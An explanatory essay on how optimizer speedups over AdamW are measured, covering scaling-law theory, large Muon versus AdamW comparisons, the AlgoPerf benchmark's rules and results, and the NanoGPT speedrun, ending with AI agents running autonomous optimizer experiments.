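In *On the Optimizer Dependence of Neural Scaling Laws*, Ramani and Jain (2026) argue that a better preconditioner can make the loss curve steeper instead of only shifting it. The preconditioner's advantage would then grow with every doubling of model size.

They study random-feature regression, a simplified network with N fixed random features, in which training adjusts only the weights that combine them. The data vary strongly in a few directions and weakly in many others. Gradient descent learns the weak directions slowly, as in the two-weight valley, so much of the capacity of a larger model goes to waste. A preconditioner evens out the speeds and puts that capacity to use. Ramani and Jain fitted the loss to N^(−α) for data whose variation resembles that of natural language:

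| Method | Exponent α |
|---|---|
| Gradient descent | 0.118 |
| Stand-in for AdamW | 0.163 |
| Stand-in for Muon | 0.308 |

With these exponents, doubling N lowers the loss by 11% for the AdamW stand-in and 19% for the Muon stand-in. If the two start with the same loss at the same N, the AdamW stand-in needs about 1.9 times as many features as the Muon stand-in to match its loss after one doubling, and 3.4 times as many after two.

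The fall from 1.4 to 1.1 runs in the opposite direction. Ramani and Jain offer four possible reasons:

- Models of around a billion parameters may still be too small to show the long-run exponent.
- Real networks learn their own features, which may even out the directions without help from the optimizer.
- The data may look more even to larger models, leaving less for a preconditioner to correct.
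- The studies may have tuned AdamW and its rivals differently, which they think could shift a measured speedup by 0.2 to 0.3.

They consider the first two most likely but test none of them. The results on hyperparameter transfer give more support to the fourth.

Another problem with applying the theory to language models is that much of the difference in exponents comes from stopping training early. The simplified network has one best solution, which gradient descent and its preconditioned versions would all approach if they ran long enough. Ramani and Jain ran the iterative methods for 2,000 steps at every size, and for the largest N, gradient descent's loss was still about 86% above the best possible. Developers usually train larger language models for longer, which should weaken the effect.

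### Large language-model runs

Training large models with both optimizers could settle the dispute, but the cost makes a careful comparison difficult. NVIDIA's largest runs took about 5 × 10^22 FLOP each, roughly 200 times as much as the largest run in Qiu and colleagues' comparison. Researchers rarely repeat such runs with new seeds or search for the best AdamW settings at full size. Chance and unequal tuning can therefore affect the difference between two runs as well as the optimizer, so researchers cannot use that difference to distinguish a 1.1× speedup from a 1.4× speedup.

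The best-known claim for Muon came from Moonshot AI, which reported in February 2025 that Muon matched AdamW with 52% of the training FLOP, a compute-efficiency gain of 1.9. This estimate comes from models of 400 million to 1.5 billion parameters, about the same range as the disputed studies. The gain held steady across those sizes, but it would also do so if AdamW's learning rate was too low at all of them, the fault Wen and colleagues found. Moonshot later used Muon to train Kimi K2, which has about a trillion parameters. That run showed that Muon can train a model of this size, but the speedup can't be measured without a matching AdamW run.

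Qiu and colleagues also object to how Moonshot set Muon's learning rate. Moonshot rescaled Muon's updates so that their typical entry was as large as in AdamW's, then used the same learning rate for both. The typical entry of an orthogonal matrix of width d is 1/√d, so the rescaling multiplies Muon's update by about √d. According to the reasoning behind μP, the learning rate should fall as 1/√d for the rescaled update and as 1/d for AdamW. If the width quadruples, AdamW's rate should fall to a quarter but Muon's only to a half, so using AdamW's rate for both would make Muon's steps half as long as they should be.

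Khona and colleagues at NVIDIA used the same rescaling in their July 2026 comparison. They trained a model with 30 billion parameters, 3 billion of them active, on 3 trillion tokens, and one with 72 billion parameters, 8 billion active, on a trillion tokens. The table gives percentage scores on tests taken after training. The AdamW runs used batches of 25 million tokens for both models. The Muon runs used the same batch size for the smaller model and twice that for the larger one.

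| Test | AdamW, 30B | Muon, 30B | AdamW, 72B | Muon, 72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 73.4 | 73.7 | 74.6 | 74.9 |
| Coding, average | 62.2 | 62.2 | 59.0 | 63.5 |
| Mathematics, average | 79.7 | 82.5 | 84.0 | 80.8 |
| Common sense, average | 81.9 | 82.4 | 82.7 | 83.3 |

Muon had the lower training loss in both models. At 72 billion parameters, it also took about half as many steps for most of the run, because its batches were twice as large. That could save a developer with enough processors a lot of time, though it would not reduce the number of tokens.

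The test scores are a weaker guide, because differences of two or three points can evidently arise without any improvement in training. Muon led by 2.9 points in mathematics on the smaller model and trailed by 3.3 on the larger one. When Khona and colleagues retrained the larger model with Muon in a less precise number format, the loss got slightly worse but the mathematics score rose by 2.4 points.

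They give no speedup factor, and they left AdamW's averaging settings and ε unchanged when they increased its batch size. Their evidence for SOAP comes mainly from comparisons with Muon. A modified version of SOAP had slightly lower loss than Muon for most of a run on another 30-billion-parameter model. These results make it unlikely that Muon's benefit disappears just above a billion parameters, but they do not show how large the benefit is.

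### Whether fewer steps save time

Even a gain that survives in steps or tokens can disappear in wall-clock time. *Factored One-sided Adam-Moment for Practical and Scalable SOAP* (2026) reports both loss and time per step for three model sizes:

| Parameters | Muon's lead in loss over AdamW | SOAP's lead in loss over AdamW | Muon's step time relative to AdamW | SOAP's step time relative to AdamW |
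|---|---|---|---|---|
| 124 million | 0.057 | 0.065 | 1.16 | 1.72 |
| 350 million | 0.042 | 0.057 | 1.15 | 1.78 |
| 760 million | 0.041 | 0.056 | 1.15 | 2.31 |

Under the simple scaling law with an exponent of 0.05, AdamW would need about 1.34 times as much compute to match Muon's loss at 760 million parameters, but only 1.16 times as much time because Muon's steps are slower. AdamW would need about 1.5 times as much compute to match SOAP, but would get there sooner because SOAP's steps take 2.31 times as long. These estimates are rough, and the AdamW baseline may not be the strongest possible because the paper aimed to test a lower-overhead form of SOAP against Muon and SOAP.

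The time problem is worse in *Scaling Muon for Diffusion Transformers* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2026). The researchers, most of them at Meta, trained image-generating diffusion models with 1.3, 4, 9 and 15 billion parameters for 60,000 steps each on 256 GPUs. They measured image quality by FD-DINO, a distance between the features of generated and real images, where lower is better.

| Parameters | AdamW, final FD-DINO | Muon, final FD-DINO | Reduction |
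|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 billion | 53.9 | 46.1 | 15% |
| 4 billion | 51.4 | 41.6 | 19% |
| 9 billion | 41.3 | 34.0 | 18% |
| 15 billion | 40.2 | 33.5 | 17% |

Muon's advantage over AdamW at an equal number of steps did not shrink as models grew, and Muon had a lower validation loss at all four sizes. But at 1.3 billion parameters each Muon step took 1.87 times as long as an AdamW step, so Muon could save time only if AdamW needed more than 1.87 times as many steps to reach the same loss. The optimizer took 41% to 45% of Muon's step time across the four sizes. When Li and colleagues plotted loss against time, AdamW reached intermediate losses first in every model.

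Much of this overhead comes from how the software divides the work. Each processor normally stores only part of every matrix, but Muon needs the whole matrix. The basic implementation therefore sends all the parts to every processor, and each processor repeats the same orthogonalisation. NVIDIA's software assigns whole matrices to individual processors, which avoids the repetition.

Apart from overhead, the learning-rate schedule also favors AdamW in the plot against time. Both optimizers followed a 60,000-step schedule. When the 1.3-billion-parameter Muon run was half finished, an AdamW run started at the same moment would have been about 94% finished, with its learning rate almost fully decayed. A fair test would give both optimizers the same total time and let each complete its schedule. For this model, AdamW could take about 112,000 steps in the time Muon took for 60,000, but Li and colleagues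 did not train it for that long. Muon produced better final images and AdamW progressed faster partway through, but neither result shows which optimizer would do better with equal time.

To reduce the overhead, Li and colleagues orthogonalised the update only on every third step and rescaled each row separately on the other steps. This cut Muon's total step time by 16% to 24%. The best FD-DINO score stayed within 0.5% of ordinary Muon's on the two smaller models and improved by 4.5% and 2.7% on the two larger ones. At 1.3 billion parameters, a step still took 1.42 times as long as with AdamW.

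## Benchmark competitions that time training to a target

In a benchmark competition, the organisers set a target for each task and measure how long each entry takes to reach it. If they measure in seconds, slow steps count against a method. Each team tunes its own method under shared rules and has a strong reason to do it well. In most of the comparisons described so far, one group of researchers tuned every optimizer, so the results depended partly on how well that group understood each one.

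### DAWNBench and MLPerf

Researchers at Stanford ran the first competition of this kind, DAWNBench, from November 2017 to April 2018. It measured time-to-accuracy, the time needed to train a model to a target accuracy. Earlier benchmarks had mostly measured throughput, such as images processed per second, which can rise while the trained model gets worse. On ImageNet, a standard collection of about 1.2 million labelled photographs, a model had to include the right label among its five best guesses for 93% of the validation images. *Analysis of DAWNBench, a Time-to-Accuracy Machine Learning Performance Benchmark* (Coleman, Kang and colleagues, 2018) reports that the best training time fell from just under 30 minutes to under 3 minutes as new entries came in.

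This roughly tenfold drop does not measure algorithmic progress, because entrants could change the hardware, software, model and training method at once. Entries to DAWNBench and to the first round of its successor, MLPerf, used from 2 to 640 processors. An entry that finishes in a tenth of the time on 16 times as many processors has used 1.6 times as much processor time. Some of the improvement came from better methods, such as progressive resizing, which trains on small images first and larger ones later. Not all of these methods were reliable. When Coleman and colleagues ran one entry with progressive resizing five times, it reached the target only three times.

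MLPerf Training began later in 2018, and *GenAI for Systems* (2026) describes it as an industry-wide standard. Its closed division rules out new algorithms, so its results don't mix algorithmic gains with hardware gains. Entries must use the same model, optimizer and data processing as a reference program, and may adjust only certain hyperparameters. *MLPerf Training Benchmark* (Mattson, Cheng and colleagues, 2019) explains that this division exists to compare hardware and software systems. The open division allows new models and methods, but it also allows any hardware. Dahl and colleagues object that this makes it impossible to tell a better algorithm from extra computation.

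Even in the closed division, a faster time can mean less efficient training, because using more processors usually requires larger batches. In MLPerf's first round, the image classifier ResNet-50 needed about 64 passes through the data with batches of 4,000 images. With batches of 16,000, it could need more than 80, increasing computation by 30%. Between the first two rounds, six months apart and with no new hardware, the number of chips used for the fastest results grew 5.5-fold on average. On systems with exactly 16 chips, the best results improved by a factor of only 1.3, although the organisers had raised some targets. Mattson and colleagues credit better software for much of this, along with rule changes such as allowing the optimizer LARS.

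### AlgoPerf's rules

AlgoPerf takes the opposite approach to MLPerf's closed division by fixing the hardware, models and data and letting entrants change only the training method. A working group at MLCommons, which also runs MLPerf, designed it. In the first competition, every entry ran on a machine with eight NVIDIA V100 processors and trained networks for eight tasks, which the organisers call workloads. Two classify ImageNet photographs, with a ResNet-50 and a vision Transformer, and two recognise speech. The others predict clicks on advertisements, reconstruct MRI scans, predict properties of molecules and translate text.

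Each workload needs a target that is hard but possible to reach. Dahl and colleagues set the targets in three steps:

1. They trained each workload with AdamW, NAdamW and two forms of momentum, trying 200 settings of each. These runs had 75% of the time that entrants would later have.
2. They took the settings of the best run and repeated it with 20 random seeds.
3. They made the median of those 20 results the target.

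The repeats in the second step prevent one lucky run from setting an unreachable target. The time budgets are a compromise between making the targets difficult and limiting the time needed for scoring, and the organisers aimed for about 100 hours across all eight workloads.

An entry can define how the weights change at each step, what the optimizer stores, which training examples go into each batch, and how large the batches are on each workload. It can also adjust the strength of any regularisation already in the model. It cannot alter the model, add new ways of distorting the training images, or speed up the software's basic operations. A method can treat different types of layer differently, but it cannot identify a particular workload and load the best settings for it. These limits are meant to favour methods that would also work on new problems.

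Teams compete under one of two sets of tuning rules. Under external tuning, a team supplies a search range or a list of five settings, which must be the same for all workloads. The organisers try five settings on each workload and keep the fastest time. They repeat this with five sets of random seeds and use the median. Under self-tuning, a method must use one setting for all workloads or adjust itself during the timed run. In the first competition, self-tuning methods had three times as long as those under external tuning.

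The first competition also had six held-out workloads, small variations on the originals, such as a different activation function. The organisers drew them at random after entries closed. An entry that failed a variation lost its credit for the original workload.

### How the score works

For each workload, the organisers divide an entry's time by the fastest entry's time to get a slowdown factor r. The fastest entry has r = 1, and an entry that misses the target has an infinite r. The performance profile ρ(τ) is the share of workloads on which an entry's slowdown is at most τ. The score is the average height of this profile between 1 and 4:

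score = (1/3) ∫₁⁴ ρ(τ) dτ.

This is the same as giving an entry (4 − r)/3 points on each workload where r is at most 4, zero on the others, and averaging. Suppose a method is fastest on one workload, 1.3 times slower than the fastest on a second, and fails a third. It scores

(1 + 0.9 + 0) / 3 = 0.63.

A method that takes 1.6 times as long as the fastest method on all three tasks scores 0.8. The score therefore favours methods that work on every task over methods that are very fast on only some. It is also relative, so an entry's score can change when another entry is added or removed.

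### The first competition

MLCommons received 18 submissions from ten teams and could score 15 of them. *Accelerating Neural Network Training* (Kasimbeg, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) analyses the results. Producing them took about 4,000 training runs and 49,000 hours on the eight-processor machines.

Distributed Shampoo won under external tuning with a score of 0.78. It is a version of Shampoo that a team at Meta wrote to run efficiently on several processors. Schedule-Free AdamW came second with 0.71. Five entries beat the baseline, NAdamW, which scored 0.57. NAdamW had scored best by time when Dahl and colleagues compared eight optimizers.

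The table gives training times as a share of the budget. A dash means that the entry missed the target.

| Workload | NAdamW baseline | Distributed Shampoo | Schedule-Free AdamW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Click prediction | 0.94 | 0.65 | 0.67 |
| MRI reconstruction | 0.23 | 0.15 | 0.13 |
| Images, ResNet-50 | – | – | – |
| Images, vision Transformer | 0.91 | 0.43 | 0.57 |
| Speech, Conformer | 0.90 | 0.78 | 0.92 |
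| Speech, DeepSpeech | 0.65 | 0.62 | 0.78 |
| Molecules | 0.42 | 0.18 | 0.29 |
| Translation | 0.86 | 0.80 | 0.33 |

Kasimbeg and colleagues report that Distributed Shampoo trained about 28% faster than the baseline, meaning that it took about 28% less time. They divided Shampoo's time by the baseline's on each of eight workloads and took the geometric mean of the ratios, which is about 0.72. The corresponding speedup is 1 / 0.72, or about 1.39×.

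Shampoo's speedup varied widely across workloads. It was 2.3 on molecules and 2.1 on the vision Transformer, but only 1.05 on DeepSpeech and 1.08 on translation. Both methods missed the target on ResNet-50, so the calculation assigns each the full budget and counts them as equal. Without that workload, the average speedup would be about 1.45. A different choice of workloads could easily change the average further.

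The rules limit the number of trials during scoring, but not the work of choosing the five settings beforehand. Entrants knew the eight workloads and could experiment on them as much as they liked. The organisers had also tuned the baseline specifically for these rules, so it was much stronger than a default AdamW. Still, some of Shampoo's lead could come from better preparation.

Average speedups also penalise failure only lightly, because a run that misses its target counts as reaching it at the time limit. CASPR Adaptive, another matrix-preconditioned optimizer, came third by this measure with a 24% reduction in time. But it earned credit on only four of the eight workloads, and its score of 0.47 was below the baseline's.

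Under the self-tuning rules, Schedule-Free AdamW was the only entry to beat the baseline, scoring 0.85 to the baseline's 0.82 and taking 8% less time on average. It was also about 10% faster than the externally tuned baseline on the seven workloads that both could train, even though each of that baseline's results was the best of five trials.

An all-or-nothing target can be harsh. On ResNet-50, Distributed Shampoo, the baseline and a third entry each reached the target in at least one of the five repetitions but got no credit because they narrowly missed it in most. Only Generalized Adam reached it reliably. The best run during target-setting had used momentum, tuned over 200 trials. Generalized Adam can switch between momentum and Adam-like updates, which may be why it succeeded with only five trials.

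### Schedule-Free AdamW

Schedule-Free AdamW replaces learning-rate decay with averaging. It keeps two versions of the weights. The first, z, takes optimizer steps, and the second, x, is the running average of z. The method computes the gradient at a point y between them:

y = (1 − b)x + bz
z ← z − (an AdamW step, using the gradient at y)
x ← x + (z − x) / t.

Here b is a constant between 0 and 1, and t is the number of steps so far. The user keeps the averaged weights x.

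Because the learning rate stays high, z keeps fluctuating. Suppose the best value of some weight is 1, and z jumps between 0.8 and 1.2. x is the average of many such values, so it is close to 1 and nearly as good as if the learning rate had decayed.

With this method, nobody has to match a decay schedule to the length of the run in advance. The averaged weights are usable at any point, which suits a competition that stops the clock as soon as a run reaches the target. The method still has other hyperparameters, including the learning rate and weight decay.

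Averaging caused a problem with batch normalisation, a type of layer that rescales its inputs using stored estimates of their mean and variance. The original AlgoPerf entry collected these estimates at y but tested the network at x, where the layer's inputs are different, so accuracy on ResNet-50 fluctuated. A second version runs the network at x on every third step to collect the right estimates. This stabilised training, but it still did not reach the ResNet-50 target.

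### The 2026 results

In autumn 2026, the organisers published results for 13 new and old entries under the self-tuning rules. They had moved to machines with four A100 processors, cut the self-tuning allowance to 1.5 times the external-tuning budget, dropped the held-out workloads, and added a ninth workload, a language model trained on web text. *Towards Easier-to-Tune Training Algorithms* reports the scores, some of which appear below. Several methods had two entries, one in each of the software frameworks PyTorch and JAX.

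| Entry | Targets reached | Score by time | Score by steps | Score by time, targets 10% easier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule-Free AdamW v2 (PyTorch) | 6 | 0.57 | 0.53 | 0.61 |
| AdEMAMix, in effect AdamW (PyTorch) | 6 | 0.52 | 0.51 | 0.52 |
| NAdamW, old baseline (JAX) | 5 | 0.45 | 0.44 | 0.49 |
| Schedule-Free AdamW v2 (JAX) | 5 | 0.44 | 0.39 | 0.69 |
| Muon (PyTorch) | 4 | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.60 |
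| Muon (JAX) | 3 | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.45 |
| AdEMAMix (PyTorch) | 3 | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.62 |

Schedule-Free AdamW won again, reaching six of the nine targets. No entry reached the ResNet-50 target, so the highest possible score was 8/9, or 0.89. On the molecules workload, Schedule-Free AdamW took 3.4 times as long as Muon and so lost most of the credit. Without Muon's PyTorch entry, the same runs would have scored about 0.63.

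The second-place entry was, in effect, an unintentional submission of well-tuned AdamW. It was entered as AdEMAMix, which adds a slow average of past gradients to AdamW. Its settings phased in the slow average over 500,000 steps, but the workloads are designed for runs of only about 8,000 to 113,000 steps, so the average had almost no effect. On the five workloads that both this entry and the winner could train, the winner's average speedup was about 1.16.

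The entry that did use AdEMAMix's slow average came twelfth because its settings worked badly on workloads other than the language model. On the language model it was one of the two fastest, reaching the target in 27% of the budget, compared with 38% for the accidental AdamW. This speedup of 1.4 agrees with Semenov and colleagues' finding that AdEMAMix is strong in language modelling. Muon's speedup over the accidental AdamW on the same workload was about 1.2.

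### Counting steps and easing the targets

Ranking entries by steps instead of seconds moved none of them by more than one place. This is weaker evidence against slow optimizers than it may appear, because runs that exceeded their time budget still counted as failures. A method with slow steps could therefore be efficient per step and still get no credit.

When Dahl and colleagues scored their own baselines, they gave the slower methods enough time to take as many steps as the others. The optimizer SAM, which computes two gradients per step, scored 0.73 when measured by steps but 0.12 when measured by time. Distributed Shampoo scored 0.85 by steps, slightly ahead of NAdamW's 0.83. It had no score by time because its implementation ran on different hardware.

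Easing every target by 10% changed the rankings much more than counting steps did. AdEMAMix rose from twelfth place to second and Muon's PyTorch entry from sixth to fourth, while the accidental AdamW fell from second to seventh. With targets eased by 12%, Muon came first. Several optimizers had therefore narrowly missed the original targets, and a user who could accept a slightly worse model might prefer them.

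However, easing the target by 10% shortens training much more on some workloads than on others. NAdamW needs about 75% of its original time to reach the easier target on the language model, but only about 5% on click prediction. On click prediction, the eased target therefore mostly measures progress at the start of training, when some optimizers look better than they do later. Neither ranking is clearly the right one, since the original gives no credit for near misses and the eased one gives a lot of credit for early progress.

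### What Muon loses with one setting

The self-tuning rules especially disadvantage optimizers whose best settings vary from task to task. To measure this, *Towards Easier-to-Tune Training Algorithms* tried 100 settings of four optimizers on all nine workloads. Each run's score was its time budget divided by the time it needed to reach the target, so a run that used half its budget scored 2. For a run that missed the target, the paper estimated from the run's curve when it would have got there, up to twice the budget. The paper then averaged the scores over the workloads, first with the best setting for each workload and then with the best single setting for all nine.

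| Optimizer | Best setting per workload | One setting for all | Share retained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muon | 1.973 | 0.927 | 47.0% |
| NAdamW | 1.509 | 0.989 | 65.5% |
| AdEMAMix | 1.403 | 0.583 | 41.5% |
| DiLoCo | 1.279 | 0.786 | 61.4% |

DiLoCo takes several ordinary AdamW steps, then moves part of the way in their combined direction. Muon's average is 1.31 times NAdamW's with separate tuning, but slightly lower than NAdamW's with one setting. Muon's sixth place therefore largely reflects the difficulty of finding one setting that suits language models, image classifiers and graphs of molecules. A developer who trains only language models does not face this problem, so the first column is closer to their situation.

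The first column is also less reliable. It uses the best of 100 results on each workload, so its figures partly reflect luck, and some of the times are extrapolated. A very fast result on one workload can raise the average considerably.

The search ranges affect these comparisons too. The researchers searched DiLoCo's learning rate over a roughly threefold range and NAdamW's over a 500-fold range. Only 1% of DiLoCo's settings did very badly, compared with 70% of NAdamW's and 71% of Muon's. DiLoCo may be easier to tune, but its ranges had already excluded most of the bad settings.

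### Splitting Muon's work across processors

Muon's time also depends on how programmers divide its work among processors. Large runs split each matrix across processors, and basic versions of Muon make every processor collect all the pieces and repeat the same orthogonalisation. The processors can't orthogonalise only their own pieces instead, because that does not generally give the same result (*HyperParallel-FSDP*, 2026).

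Suppose a model has 80 matrices that each take one millisecond to orthogonalise, and there are eight processors. In a basic version, every processor orthogonalises all 80 matrices, which takes 80 milliseconds. If each matrix is instead assigned to one processor, which collects the pieces, orthogonalises the matrix and sends the result back, each processor handles ten matrices in 10 milliseconds, plus communication time.

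In *DMuon* (2026), engineers at X Square Robot report that simple versions of Muon can take more than twice as long as computing the gradients. Their software gives each matrix an owner, balances the load and speeds up the orthogonalisation. It made the optimizer's part of the step 7 to 163 times faster, but whole training steps only 1.5 to 3 times faster, because the gradients take as long as before. Communication can also run while the processors are busy with other matrices. According to *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), combining this overlap with matrix owners roughly halved the optimizer's time in a full-scale training run.

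In *Dion3*, Amsel, Zhang and colleagues (2026) cut the optimizer's part of the training step from 26 times as long as AdamW's to 4 times as long on a model with 7 billion parameters. Some of this saving comes from changing the algorithm, since Dion3 orthogonalises only some of each matrix's rows at every step. They also explain that Moonshot AI had less trouble with Muon in its trillion-parameter model because most of the model's matrices were small and the software happened to keep most of them whole. Overheads measured on one system can therefore be a poor guide to overheads on another.

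In AlgoPerf, Muon's JAX entry repeated the work on every processor, while its PyTorch entry split it. The two also used different hyperparameters, so the researchers changed one factor at a time:

| Framework | Division of work | Hyperparameters from | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| JAX | repeated | JAX entry | 0.285 |
| PyTorch | repeated | JAX entry | 0.297 |
| PyTorch | split | JAX entry | 0.314 |
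| PyTorch | split | PyTorch entry | 0.423 |
| PyTorch | repeated | PyTorch entry | 0.383 |

With the better hyperparameters, splitting the work raised the score by 0.04. Changing the hyperparameters raised it by 0.11, so tuning mattered more than efficient code. Splitting helped most on click prediction and translation, where large matrices make up much of the model. It made little difference on the language model, because computing the gradients took most of the time.

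### The effect of the software framework

Differences between PyTorch and JAX also affect the rankings. While preparing the first competition, the organisers found that the same network could run up to 60% slower in one framework than in the other. After much work, they reduced most of the differences to within 12%.

Larger speed gaps between JAX and PyTorch returned in 2026. Schedule-Free AdamW's steps took about 2.4 times as long in PyTorch as in JAX on ResNet-50, and 1.7 times as long on the vision Transformer. On DeepSpeech, JAX was more than five times slower, partly because the organisers had switched off a faster component that computed gradients incorrectly. Only JAX entries reached the vision Transformer's target, and only PyTorch entries reached DeepSpeech's. The winner's lead over the JAX entries is therefore partly due to software. Its lead over the accidental AdamW, which also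 used PyTorch, is better evidence about the method.

### Small models and short runs

The runs are also small. The language model's self-tuning budget is about 13 hours on four processors, which allows at most about 6 × 10^19 FLOP at their theoretical peak of about 3 × 10^14 FLOP per second each. NVIDIA's largest comparisons of Muon and AdamW used about 800 times as much. AlgoPerf can therefore show whether a method works on many kinds of network, but not whether its gain shrinks or grows in large runs. Language modelling also counts for only a ninth of the score, and the winning entry missed the language modelling target.

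## Public speed records on a small language model

The NanoGPT speedrun is a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible on eight NVIDIA H100 processors. It is organised by Keller Jordan, one of Muon's inventors. Entrants can change almost anything, whereas AlgoPerf restricts changes so that its results isolate the training method. A run finishes when the model's validation loss on FineWeb, a public collection of web text, reaches 3.28, which corresponds to a typical probability of 3.8% for the right token. Jordan (2024) explains in *Modded-NanoGPT* that the target comes from the researcher Andrej Karpathy's replication of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model. Karpathy's version had 124 million parameters and needed 45 minutes of training on 10 billion tokens.

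Contestants publish their code, and each record builds on the last, so a new method has to beat a baseline that many people have already tuned. They can change the architecture, optimizer, batch size and number format, but not the stream of training text. They must submit enough runs to show, at a significance level of 1%, that the average loss is at most 3.28. The recorded time excludes compile time, which was about five minutes in early 2025.

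### From 45 minutes to 6.7 seconds

The table lists some of the records, with speedups in time over Karpathy's run.

| Date | Record | Speedup | Main change in this record |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | 45 min | 1 | Karpathy's replication |
| June 2024 | 31.4 min | 1.4 | tuned learning rate, newer position encoding |
| October 2024 | 24.9 min | 1.8 | Muon |
| November 2024 | 5.03 min | 8.9 | faster attention software |
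| January 2025 | 2.99 min | 15 | several changes to attention and Muon |
| May 2026 | 81.2 s | 33 | a learned correction to attention |
| by October 2026 | 39.9 s | 68 | a phrase table, 8-bit arithmetic, fewer layers |
| October 2026 | 6.7 s | 403 | hints from a much larger phrase table |

The first improvement made training 1.43 times faster, partly by tuning the baseline's learning rate and partly by using a newer way of encoding word positions. Switching to the Muon optimizer made training another 1.26 times faster. That figure understates Muon's value because every processor was still repeating the optimizer's work. Two weeks later, dividing that work among the processors made training a further 1.16 times faster.

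After January 2025, the record time fell in small steps. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* (2025) describes a fall from 3 minutes to 2 minutes 20 seconds, much of it from changes published only in the contest's code. The record took about 60 steps to fall from 2.99 minutes to 81.2 seconds, an average reduction of 1.3% per step.

The last two records used a different approach, described in *N-gram hinted language modeling* (Brunborg, 2026), which cut the time from 39.9 to 6.7 seconds by using the machine's idle CPUs. The CPUs build a table of which tokens follow each n-gram, a sequence of n tokens, in 37 billion tokens of training text. During training and validation, the network receives the most common continuations as hints and learns how much weight to give them. For example, if the validation text quotes a line from *Moby-Dick* that appears twice in those 37 billion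 tokens, a small network would almost certainly not have memorised the line, but the table contains it. On several such passages, losses were 3.4 to 4.6 for a model without hints and 0.03 to 0.19 for the record model. Brunborg attributes most of the overall gain to more ordinary text, such as birthday wishes and advertisements.

The method is 403 times faster than Karpathy's run, but its table draws on 3.7 times as many tokens, so the size of the efficiency gain depends on the unit. A count of the network's FLOP would omit the table. The rules permit the table because they require only a valid probability for each validation token, however the system produces it. The gain could be much smaller for a larger network trained for months, which would already have learned many of these phrases, though nobody appears to have tested this.

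### Records smaller than the difference between two machines

Three Yale students set the 81.2-second record, and one of them, who writes as djdumpling, describes how. When a model's attention layer processes a token, its output partly repeats information that the token already carries. The students subtracted some of this repeated part and let training choose how much. The correction lowered the loss slightly, which allowed them to shorten the training schedule. These are averages over ten runs on their development machine:

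| Version | Scheduled steps | Time | Validation loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous record | 1,440 | 80.40 s | 3.2794 |
| Shorter schedule only | 1,410 | 78.76 s | 3.2832 |
| Shorter schedule with correction | 1,410 | 79.85 s | 3.2787 |

Removing 30 steps saved 1.64 seconds, but the correction made each remaining step slower, which added back 1.09 seconds. The speedup is 1.021 measured in steps and 1.007 measured in time.

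Differences this small are hard to measure. Losses varied between seeds with a standard deviation of about 0.0014. Removing 30 steps raised the loss by 0.0038, so one standard deviation equals the effect of about 11 steps, more than a third of the number removed. Hardware matters even more. The previous record's code took about 82 seconds on the official machine and 86 on a rented one with eight processors of the same type. That gap is several times larger than the improvement, so only times from the same machine can show which version is faster.

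The students also tried AdEMAMix and a schedule-free version of Adam, without success, though each had come first in another benchmark. djdumpling suspects that both need more than 1,500 steps for their running averages to become useful. New learning-rate schedules also failed, but the students had not tuned them, while the existing schedule had been tuned for months. The speedrun can therefore make a good new method look bad, the opposite of the usual problem with untuned baselines.

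### A separate contest that counts only steps

In April 2026, Jordan added a contest for optimizers, called Track 3. It fixes the model, the data and the batch size. Contestants can change the optimizer, the starting weights, the learning-rate schedule and related hyperparameters. The winner is whoever reaches a loss of 3.28 in the fewest steps, regardless of how long those steps take.

*Leaderboard*, a page where a group of AI agents tracked their own attempts, reproduces the first entries and their settings. The later figures come from two reports by the AI company Prime Intellect.

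| Entry | Steps | Speedup over AdamW in steps |
|---|---|---|
| AdamW | 5,625 | 1.00 |
| Muon, first settings | 3,600 | 1.56 |
| Muon, second settings | 3,500 | 1.61 |
| Muon, tuned further | 3,250 | 1.73 |
| Best human entry, May 2026 | 2,990 | 1.88 |
| Best AI agent, May 2026 | 2,930 | 1.92 |
| Claim awaiting acceptance, August 2026 | 2,600 | 2.16 |

Better settings alone cut the number of steps Muon needed from 3,600 to 3,250, a speedup of 1.11. Raising the learning rate from 0.020 to 0.025 and the weight decay from 0.0100 to 0.0125 saved the first 100 of those steps. Wen and colleagues measured about the same factor for Muon's total speedup over AdamW at 1.2 billion parameters.

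AdamW seems to have received much less tuning. Its entry used a peak learning rate of 0.0015 and a β₂ of 0.95. When Wen and colleagues searched thoroughly on a model of nearly the same size, they settled on a learning rate of 0.008 and a β₂ of 0.98. The architectures and batch sizes differ, so those values might not suit Track 3, but a learning rate five times lower is a reason to doubt that AdamW was well tuned. If tuning helped AdamW as much as it helped Muon, AdamW would need about 5,080 steps and Muon's speedup would fall back from 1.73 to 1.56.

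Even 1.56 is higher than the 1.3 to 1.4 that Wen and colleagues found for their smallest models. They used a different architecture and many of their runs were longer, so both results could be right.

### The test against lucky seeds

Track 3 requires a loss some margin below the 3.28 target, since a contestant could otherwise repeat a run until one random seed reached the target by chance. According to *Leaderboard*, a single run needs a loss below 3.275. The average of several runs is less noisy, so it can be closer to 3.28.

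Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* (2026) uses a similar rule with eight runs. Their average must be below

3.28 − 0.004 / √8 ≈ 3.2786.

The loss has a standard deviation of 0.0013 between seeds, so the average of eight runs has a standard error of about 0.00046. The margin of 0.0014 is three times that, so a recipe whose true loss is exactly 3.28 would pass about once in a thousand attempts. Under this rule, the tuned Muon baseline needs 3,290 steps instead of 3,250, a difference equal to a good part of the gap between some neighbouring records.

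The rule protects less against false passes when someone tests thousands of recipes. Among a thousand recipes that sit exactly at the target, one should pass by luck, so a recipe that passes still needs retesting with new seeds.

Loss also varies between runs with the same seed, because the processors do not always add numbers in the same order. Prime Intellect found that this variation was much smaller than the variation between seeds. Comparing two recipes on a shared seed can therefore reveal differences that would otherwise take many more runs to detect.

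### Two agents and 10,000 runs

Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) describes two AI agents' work on Track 3 over two weeks. The agents were OpenAI's Codex, running GPT-5.5, and Anthropic's Claude Code, running Opus 4.7. Together they made about 10,000 training runs and used 14,000 H200 processor-hours, or about 1.4 per run.

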